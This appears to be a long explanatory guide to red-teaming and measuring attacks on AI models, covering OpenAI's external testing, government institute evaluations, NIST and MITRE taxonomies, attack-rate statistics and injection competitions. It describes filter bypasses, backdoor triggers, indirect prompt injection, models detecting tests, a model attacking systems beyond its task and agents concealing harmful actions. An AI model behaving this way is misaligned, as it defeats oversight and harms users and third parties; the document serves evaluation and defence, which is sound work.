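Before they start, testers learn what the model can do, which safeguards it has, which risks have priority and how to record what they find. To discover unfamiliar risks, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them explore. For a known risk, it can specify the domain, the threat model and the form of the answer.

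The interface also affects the results. An API, which connects software to the model, lets testers send prompts by script, while the ordinary product shows them what a user would see. OpenAI has also built feedback platforms that show several replies to one prompt side by side and ask set questions about them. Testers explore more freely in a chat window, while a form produces tidier data on a narrower set of questions.

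OpenAI usually asks for findings in a fixed format. Common elements are:

- the prompt and the reply, or the whole conversation
- the category of risk
- a risk level on a stated scale, such as low, medium or high
- the reasons for that level, with any context a reader needs

The last element is easy to skip, but without it, an engineer who sees "high" next to a paragraph of organic chemistry six months later won't know whether the tester meant that the recipe works or only that the subject is alarming. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the format will have to change as conversations get longer and models work with images, sound and tools.

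### Repeatable evaluations

OpenAI's staff review the testers' reports and decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they must write one or change the model's intended behaviour. A pentest seldom needs this step, because everyone agrees that one customer should not see another's invoice. With a model, a tester and a provider may disagree about whether a reply is a failure at all. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices was both a fraud risk and a product defect. OpenAI defined the correct behaviour as keeping to the preset voices, then built safeguards and an evaluation that detects departures from the chosen voice.

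The white paper's fullest example of turning findings into an evaluation is DALL-E 3, which gets its prompts from a language model that first rewrites what the user typed:

1. Testers exploring freely found gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexually explicit images and images of self-harm.
2. OpenAI used their prompts as seeds, and GPT-4 generated many more.
3. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable.

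OpenAI could easily rerun such a test whenever it changed the system. But GPT-4 both produced the extra prompts and graded the responses, so if it misunderstood a policy, the error could affect both, and nobody would see it in the score. People should check a sample of the grades.

Human testers also find things that nobody would have thought to measure. Some discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. OpenAI then tested whether GPT-4 could encode a passage for another model to decode. Testers of an earlier DALL-E system got explicit images past its filters with "visual synonyms", harmless words for something that looks like the forbidden thing, such as "red liquid" for blood. An automated evaluation built before those discoveries would have missed both, because it covers variations on known problems. Each major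 new ability therefore calls for another round of human exploration.

### Limits of expert probing

Ahmad and colleagues name six limits. Findings go out of date as the model changes. The work takes a lot of time and money, and organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale. Testers who imagine abuse and read the results can suffer psychological harm, especially if they belong to the groups under attack, so the paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. A newly discovered jailbreak could help criminals if it leaked. Outside researchers gain an advantage over rivals without early access. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge how dangerous an answer is.

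The last of these has become much more serious since 2024. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Argon scored near the maximum on Apollo's sabotage capability tests and beat the human baselines, which left Apollo less confident about the limits of Argon's abilities.

Argon also showed a seventh problem, which is that a model may recognize when it is being tested. It misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but Apollo trusted the improvement less because Argon stated far more often that it might be in a test. When asked whether it was being evaluated, Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently with customers. More testers or better instructions won't fix this, but realistic test scenarios and monitoring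 after release should help.

### Automated attackers and OpenAI's current testing

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) summarises a study of automated red teaming that OpenAI published together with the white paper. Programs could already generate attacks in bulk, but they tended either to repeat a known trick or to invent new ones that failed. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4T to brainstorm goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, then trained a second model to achieve each goal by trial and error. The reward for the second model had several parts. The researchers used moderation models and a rule written for the particular goal to check whether an attack had worked. They also added a diversity reward, which was higher for attacks that differed from earlier attempts, to discourage the model from repeating one successful trick.

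Those models are now several generations old, but OpenAI still combines human and automated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model it released in September, reports separate evaluations of fixed jailbreak prompts, jailbreaks spread over several messages, and prompt injection. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, and attacked Astra with its latest internal red-teaming models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the difficult requests in its evaluations came from real use as well as from human red teamers. A new provider has no such record to draw on.

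The results now matter more in the company's decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In *Path to Astra*, published two days before the system card, OpenAI judged Astra its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

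A model with that ability can do damage before any customer uses it, so testing shortly before release comes too late for some of the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes measures for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When its staff begin to use a model, OpenAI monitors the model closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. After release, the protections have to work against misuse and misalignment at scale. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

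The white paper's method fits best between staff use and public release. A provider of a modest model can reasonably concentrate its effort there. A provider near the frontier needs several tests, of which expert probing before release is only one.

### Microsoft's alliance and government institutes

Other programmes have made different choices about who sets the questions. In July 2026 Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes how the company gives unconditional funding to 18 university labs on six continents for safety research of their choice. It also describes a network, still being built, of specialists who can join Microsoft's red team when a test requires knowledge of a particular language, region or technical field.

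The gifts let labs work independently, but a lab that chooses its own subject may never examine the model Microsoft is about to ship. The sums are also small by industry standards. The Alignment Research Group at New York University received $25,000, according to NYU (2026), and if every lab got the same, the total would be $450,000. The specialist network is closer to OpenAI's method, but Microsoft's announcement does not include terms for the specialists' access or their right to publish.

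Government institutes are harder for a provider to influence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the filters that block hacking turned off, to see what the model would attempt without them. It simulated the whole environment so that no real system could be harmed, and it published its finding under its own name. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked software outside the limits of its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both statements can be true, because the institute measured one kind of misconduct with a safeguard removed, while OpenAI was summarising many tests. A customer who plans to give Astra access to a code repository would want to know about both.

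For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), UK AISI again disabled the models' safeguards. Both models broke into a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. This is strong evidence of ability but, as the institute points out, it doesn't show what the public versions will do with their safeguards on.

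In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests models by agreement with their developers. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to provide early access, as Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports. According to teiss' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, Anthropic has handed over unreleased models and detailed documentation, while Microsoft promised shared datasets and workflows without specifying any models. US officials are looking mainly for threats to national security, from cyberattacks to military misuse. A provider that relied on these tests alone would probably learn little about biased hiring advice or invented legal citations, both of which fall within OpenAI's 16 areas.

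OpenAI and the government institutes therefore both test models with safeguards removed. OpenAI differs in testing for a broader range of risks and in recruiting its own experts, whose contracts let it approve what they publish.

### Control over testers, access and publication

Those contracts are the main reason to doubt the results. The provider picks the testers, decides what they see and can stop them from publishing. Excerpts that OpenAI has released from its agreements require assessors to get written approval before they publish research. They also define the outputs of unreleased models, and any work that assessors produce with them, as confidential. An assessor who found something alarming in an unreleased model could not tell the public without OpenAI's permission. Assessors who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

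OpenAI replies that outside assessors protect it against merely confirming its own beliefs, and that it reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. It also points out that several assessors have published reports on its models after review, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The payment rule removes the crudest conflict of interest but doesn't affect who gets invited. The published reports show that OpenAI approves some work, but outsiders can't tell how many reports it didn't approve.

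OpenAI's approach to its open-weight gpt-oss models is a more convincing answer. The company retrained the models to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve with the weights. Few organisations could repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers could see where the assessors and the company had disagreed, which they can't do when a system card only thanks its testers.

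Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Prompting a model also cannot reveal some risks that depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model.

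After the incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the first pilots, which followed in November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and review the company's own alignment evaluations. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full report.

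Critics say this falls well short of the promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but doubts that all four are doing the same job. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

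OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Ahmad, who now leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, called the access deep and said it covers some of the researchers' most sensitive tools.

The critics are right about the promise, but the pilots improve on the older contracts because assessors may now describe what they were not allowed to see. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These disclosures let readers judge how much a favourable report is worth. The ban on publishing results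 about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction, since Apollo expects some of the most serious risks to arise during internal use.

Transluce's published terms give it no say over whether OpenAI releases a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Ahmad and colleagues (2024) similarly wrote that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Some of that outside pressure now comes from legal duties on providers in California and the European Union.

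### A smaller provider's version

Suppose a company of 40 people has tuned an open-weight model to help technicians in chemistry laboratories and plans to publish the new weights. It can't recruit experts for all 16 areas and doesn't need to, because three or four hypotheses would cover most of what its tuning could have changed, such as whether the model now helps with toxic gases or gives technicians unsafe advice about storage. Two chemists, a laboratory safety officer and someone experienced with jailbreaks could test these in a few weeks. The company should also name the areas it didn't test, such as cybersecurity, so that readers don't assume the model passed in them. A company that only builds on a commercial model through an API has an application to test instead, and can start from the provider's system card.

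The company can copy most of the white paper's procedure at little cost. It can write proper instructions, use the same report format and turn the best prompts into a test that it reruns after every change. Because it has the weights, it can compare the model before and after its own safety training. It can also pay testers the same amount whatever they find and offer them support if the material is distressing.

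Once the company publishes the weights, it can't rely on the protections in the last row of the access table. It has to assume that someone will try to train the safeguards away, and should try this itself before release. It can't match the scale of OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, but it can run a small version and pay an outside specialist to criticise the method.

The company cannot copy other parts of OpenAI's programme because it has no real conversations to draw on and no purpose-built attacking models, and a government institute is unlikely to spend time on a product of this size. However, the company can offer its testers more freedom than OpenAI does. A contract that lets them publish any finding after 90 days, except working instructions for causing harm, would make a favourable report more believable and cost the company almost nothing.

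## Controlled measurement of attacks with the NIST taxonomy

Suppose one of the small provider's chemists gets the tuned model to recommend an unsafe way of storing a solvent. The provider then knows the model can fail, but not how often it does or whether another round of safety training would help. It needs a controlled measurement, in which testers fix the attack conditions in advance, count successes and failures, and state how uncertain the count is.

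NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy helps testers set the conditions of a measurement, because it gives them standard terms for an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Testers need ordinary statistics for the calculations.

### How NIST classifies attacks

The current final edition, AI 100-2 E2025, dates from March 2025. In it, Hamin and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions:

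- The type of system. Predictive AI sorts or scores things, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content.
- The stage of the life cycle. The attacker strikes either during training or after deployment.
- The attacker's goal. An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (availability), make it produce wrong results that serve the attacker (integrity), or learn restricted information (privacy). Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.
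- The attacker's capabilities. Some attackers can only send inputs, which NIST calls query access. Others can alter the training data, change the model itself, or edit the documents and web pages that the system reads while it runs. The last of these is "resource control".
- The attacker's knowledge. NIST uses the same scale from black-box to white-box that contracts use for testers' access, but here it describes the attacker. A tester who has the weights may still be simulating a stranger who doesn't, so a specification should state both.

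The best-known families of attack are evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and misuse. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Researchers did this to a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Criminals often use cruder methods. One study of a commercial phishing-page detector found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images. A test that used only mathematically optimised images would not have measured these attacks.

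Poisoning means tampering with the training data or the model. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their contents. Poisoned data can plant a backdoor, such as a phrase that switches off a chatbot's refusals whenever a user types it.

Privacy attacks extract information about the training data, the model or the private material that a system can read. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients' records, finding a person's record in that data reveals their diagnosis. The typical misuse attack is a jailbreak, but an attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

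These families overlap because evasion and poisoning are methods, while privacy and misuse are goals. For example, the backdoor phrase uses poisoning to enable misuse.

The 2025 edition also has an index that gives each attack a code. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and it appears under availability, integrity and privacy, because hidden text in a web page could disable an assistant's search function, make it recommend a fraudulent shop or have it forward the user's email. The code alone doesn't show what the attacker was trying to do, so a test report should state that too. The report should also name the attack, since NIST has found an error on the first page of the index and has not yet issued a new edition. Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, said the index makes compliance-checking products, among other things, easier to build, but such products invite the same box-ticking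 as OWASP's Top 10.

Hamin and colleagues leave ordinary intrusions to cybersecurity taxonomies and exclude errors that occur without an attacker, such as an invented legal citation. They also decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use.

### Agents in the 2026 draft

The 2025 edition covers agent security in about half a page and describes research on it as early-stage. For testers, the most useful addition in the draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, is a separate index of attacks on agentic systems, which NIST says allows more precise references.

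Under the 2025 codes, a hidden instruction that spoils a summary and one that makes an agent run malicious code can both be classified as NISTAML.015, although the second is far more dangerous and requires a different test. The new codes in the draft by Hamin and colleagues should fix this, but the draft is still open for comment and the codes could change. A contract signed this winter should therefore cite the 2025 codes and describe any attack on an agent in words.

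### From one entry to a test specification

Suppose the broadband company now wants its support assistant to issue refunds. The obvious worry is that a customer will hide an instruction in an attachment and collect money when an employee asks the assistant to process the ticket. In NIST's terms, this is indirect prompt injection with an integrity goal. To turn the entry into a test, the company has to settle several things the taxonomy leaves open:

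| Item | Choice for the refund test |
|---|---|
| Goal | A £50 refund to an account that the attacker controls |
| Capability | Control over the text of one attachment |
| Knowledge | The refund tool's name and input format, but not the system prompt |
| Target | One fixed version of the model, prompt, tools and filters, with a fresh session for each attempt |
| Budget | 30 attack texts, each run 10 times, for 300 attempts in total |
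| Success | The assistant requests the refund, whether or not it tells the employee |
| Judge | A script that searches the tool log for the attacker's account number |

The success criterion can change the result more than the choice of model does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the concealment criterion, so its official rate was 8.5%. Concealment matters if a user could undo the damage. The broadband company loses the £50 either way, so it should measure only whether the agent took the harmful action.

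The competition's two judges are also worth copying. A program checked the agent's actions against a pattern, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with a threshold of 7. The organisers based that threshold on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. A program is the better judge whenever a successful attack shows up in a log. Where only a language model can do the grading, the report should include how often human graders disagreed with it. NIST still lists how to validate language models as judges as an open question.

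The attack budget needs the most thought. In the refund test, the attackers write 30 texts in advance and never see the results. This takes little work and is easy to repeat, but a real fraudster would look at the results and try something else.

### Success rates and margins of error

Suppose 12 of the 300 attempts produce a refund. With *s* successes in *n* attempts, the attack success rate is

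$$\hat{p} = \frac{s}{n} = \frac{12}{300} = 4\%$$

A second run of the same test would probably give a slightly different number. If the attempts are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{300}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The true rate is therefore plausibly between 1.8% and 6.2%. This formula is inaccurate when successes are few, so statisticians prefer the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate. Here it gives 2.3% to 6.9%. If a new version of the assistant scores 3% on the same test, the company shouldn't announce an improvement.

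With no successes at all, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is absurd. The tester should instead ask how high the true rate could be before 300 failures in a row became surprising. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* straight failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 300 attempts at an attack fail, we can claim with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%, but not that it never works.

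In the broadband company's retest, the ordinary billing question leaked no invoices in 50 attempts, compared with one in 50 before the fix. By the same rule, the leak rate after the fix could still be as high as about 6%, so this test alone doesn't show that the fix made a difference.

Published results often lack these margins. NIST notes that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars and other basic expressions of uncertainty.

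### Repeated attempts

The pass@k calculation from the invoice test works for any success rate *p* and any number *k* of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At 1% per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. By the rule for clean results, the true rate could still be 1% after 300 failed attacks, so the company can't rule out a 63% chance that someone with 100 tries gets a refund. To rule out a chance above 10%, it would need about 2,850 clean attempts.

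*k* therefore depends on the application as well as the attacker. If the company locks an account after three suspicious attachments, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has about a 3% chance of succeeding per account. Limiting attempts can reduce risk more than extensive safety training. But it doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can run a private copy as often as their hardware allows.

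### Correlated attempts and adaptive attackers

The formulas assume that each attempt is like a fresh roll of the same die. Real attempts seldom are.

Suppose all 12 refunds came from two of the 30 attack texts, each of which worked in six runs out of ten. The average is still 4%, and the formula gives an attacker with 100 tries a 98% chance of success. But an attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 7% chance of having picked one that works. Someone who already knows which texts work has a 60% chance on the first try. The testers should therefore publish the results for each text alongside the average.

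The margin of error is also wrong in this case, because ten runs of one text tell the testers less than ten different texts. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of runs per text and $\rho$ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In this example $\rho$ is about 0.55, so the 300 attempts are worth only about 50 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.2 percentage points to 5.4. With so few effective attempts, that margin is itself only a rough guide. More texts with fewer runs each would have been a better use of the same budget.

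Defences can be correlated too. Hamin and colleagues warn that filters which are themselves language models may fail on the same attacks as the models they monitor. If a model follows 5% of injections and a filter misses 5%, the combined rate is 0.25% only if those failures are independent, so testers have to measure the whole system rather than multiply the two rates.

Adaptive attackers cause the opposite error. They learn from each refusal, so *p* rises as they go, and a rate measured with fixed prompts is too low. Hamin and colleagues describe many defences against evasion that looked strong against weak attacks and later failed. In one study, researchers designed attacks for 13 published defences and got past all of them. The NIST taxonomy recommends that anyone who proposes a defence also try seriously to break it. It cautions that even then, an evaluation may miss weaknesses that attackers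 with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit.

No formula corrects for this, because nobody knows in advance how quickly an attacker will learn. A practical approach is to run two tests. One uses fixed attack texts to produce a score that engineers can track across versions. The other gives skilled people a stated number of hours to attack the system, which shows what happens when attackers can adapt.

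### Scale AI's fixed prompts

Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, published a large test of the first kind in November 2026. It had sent 1,849 prompts to six models that September. The prompts, each a single message written by a person, covered eight kinds of capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged a reply to be a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst model, whose weights are public, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%.

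The gap between 44% and 16% is far too large to be chance, since the simple margin of error on the 44% is only about 2.3 points. The scores below 1% are harder to interpret because they mean fewer than 19 violations in 1,849 replies. If the judge wrongly flagged one reply in 200, about nine of those could be mistakes. It may also have missed some real violations. At such low rates, a tester should have people read every flagged reply, which would take an afternoon, and a sample of the replies that passed.

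The margin also depends on what the 44% is meant to describe. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, which requires a different calculation. The 2.3 points apply to the wider population, and only if Scale's prompts resemble a random sample of the requests attackers make. A set designed to cover eight capabilities and 20 tactics probably doesn't, so the 44% describes Scale's prompts well but is only a loose guide to what actual criminals do.

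Scale's scoring method may be more useful to other testers than its results. Oathout and colleagues point out that most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% but be useless to them. Scale therefore has graders first rate how harmful the request is from the prompt alone, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. Graders then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Scale also writes four versions of a prompt on the same topic to see whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

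Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. They also recommend scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. The published test falls short of this second piece of Scale's own advice because its 1,849 prompts are single messages. A model that scored below 1% on them may do worse against an attacker who spreads a request over several messages.

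### A competition with 464 attackers

Dziemian and colleagues' competition let attackers adapt. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with sponsorship from UK AISI and several model developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, some wrote code, and some operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario gave the attacker control over a fixed part of one email, file or web page. Participants could see how the agent responded and revise their attacks before asking for a verdict.

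After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the study's design now matters more than its rankings.

The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that participants wouldn't all attack the most famous one. These precautions matter more because several of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were in the contest. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

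The attackers also knew more than real ones usually would, because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is fair given how much the attackers knew, but someone more skilled than these 464 people, or a program that can try millions of variations, could exceed those rates.

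For agents using tools, the paper gives a rate of 4.82% with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The simple formula gives about the same width for 90,000 independent attempts, but these attempts weren't independent. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One participant wrote a whole family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. With a slightly different group of participants, the rate could easily have fallen outside the interval.

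Even a confirmed attack may not be repeatable. When the organisers reran a selection of winning attacks against the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If a client can't reproduce a tester's exploit on the first try, that doesn't mean the tester made it up.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier Gray Swan competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The organisers built a benchmark from the successful attacks and ran it against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, rising to nearly 100% for most models with ten. The single-attack rates were high because every attack in the benchmark had already worked on some model, so the test represents a criminal who has bought a list of proven attacks.

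### Uplift studies with people

Neither kind of test shows whether a successful attack would matter, because a jailbroken model may only repeat information already in textbooks. Scale's graders read replies to estimate uplift, the amount a model adds to what a person could do without it. A more direct method is to give people a task and measure how well they do it.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, call these human uplift studies. They resemble clinical trials. Researchers recruit people with a chosen level of skill and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups attempt the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, but only one group can use the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

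Suppose 30 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, and its 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}+\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} \approx 12 \text{ percentage points}$$

The model might add 22 points or nothing. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points, the researchers would need about 570 people in each group. Few organisations could pay for that if the task takes a week in a laboratory. A provider that announces "no significant uplift" after a small study may have recruited too few people to detect any, so readers should look for the margin of error first.

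The comparison group also needs care. If its members may use a search engine, the study measures what the model adds beyond web search. If some of them secretly use another chatbot, the study will underestimate the uplift. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about difficulties like these and describe emerging solutions, including standard task libraries and versioned infrastructure for running the studies. Versioning matters because a trial can last for months, and the provider may update the model during that time.

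*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a checklist of four kinds of validity from older experimental sciences: whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the model caused the difference, whether the task measures what researchers care about, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. The paper adds a principle on transparency and repeatability. For dangerous abilities, the third question is usually the hardest to answer. A novice who passes a written virology quiz, for example, may still be incompetent in a laboratory.

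Government guidance is at an early stage. On 24 November 2026 NIST released SP 2400-801, a draft on best practices for evaluating uplift, and is taking comments until 22 February. Until NIST publishes a final version, a provider that cites the draft should also describe its own study in full.

A provider deciding whether to release a model needs to measure both uplift and attack success, because one can be high when the other is low. Criminals may gain nothing new from a model that anyone can jailbreak, while a jailbreak that works only once in a thousand attempts may produce information that no textbook contains.

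### Rates from different tests

Buyers will see attack success rates side by side in sales material. The published tests show why they shouldn't rank them:

| Test | Attack | Success | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oathout and colleagues | Fixed single messages | A harmful reply specific enough to act on | Prompts | Under 1% to 44% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | People attacking directly and indirectly | A broken policy | User sessions | 12.7% on average |
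| Dziemian and colleagues | People attacking indirectly | A harmful action, usually also hidden from the user | Attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The 2025 competition recorded an average of 27.1% for indirect attacks. Some agents may have become several times safer within a year, but comparing the two figures doesn't establish this, because the later competition had different models and scenarios, usually required concealment, and used a different denominator.

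The choice of denominator alone can quadruple an attack success rate. In the 2026 competition, participants submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts for judging, generally the promising ones. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Another reasonable measure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. On that measure, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 0.5% to 35%, because attackers succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

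The choice of attacks can also change how models rank, so a vendor could make almost any model look good by testing it with attacks that had worked on a weaker one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the competition by a wide margin. But when the organisers ran the same 2,679 winning attacks against every model, 45% worked on Gemini, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus.

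Hamin and colleagues describe results in this field as "routinely incomparable" because studies don't share assumptions and methods. NIST is working on this problem, but in early 2026 its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on another draft, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

A provider can still compare two versions of its own model fairly. It runs the same attack texts against both, with the same settings, number of runs and judge, and compares the results text by text. It then gives skilled attackers a fresh budget to attack the new version. Without this second step, the new version has an unfair advantage, because the testers wrote the texts to beat the old version and the provider may have trained the new one on them.

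## Reports of real attacks in MITRE ATLAS

A fair comparison shows which of two models better resists a given attack, but someone has to choose the attack first. For the refund test, the broadband company chose an instruction hidden in an attachment because that was the obvious worry, but less obvious attacks may already have worked on similar software. MITRE ATLAS collects attacks from research papers, demonstrations and real incidents, and a team can use them in its own tests.

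### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

ATLAS is short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE built it on the pattern of ATT&CK, its broader catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is an attacker's aim at one step, such as getting into the system (Initial Access) or getting data out of it (Exfiltration).
- A technique is a way to achieve that aim. Some techniques have sub-techniques. LLM Prompt Injection, for example, has separate entries for direct and indirect injection.
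- A mitigation is a defence against one or more techniques, such as having a person approve an agent's actions.
- A case study follows one attack from start to finish and labels the steps with techniques.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, lists 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, so a security analyst who knows ATT&CK will recognise most of the structure. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a stand-in for the target model.

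Sources give different numbers of techniques in ATLAS. An archived copy of MITRE's May file, *MITRE ATLAS*, lists 101. The July file has the same last-modified date, 27 May, so the number probably hadn't changed. But in August, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gave 170 techniques, along with 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, probably included sub-techniques.

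Counts also go out of date quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE switched to monthly releases this year. A test report should therefore give the ATLAS release as well as the technique number, just as it should give the year of an OWASP list.

### The maturity field

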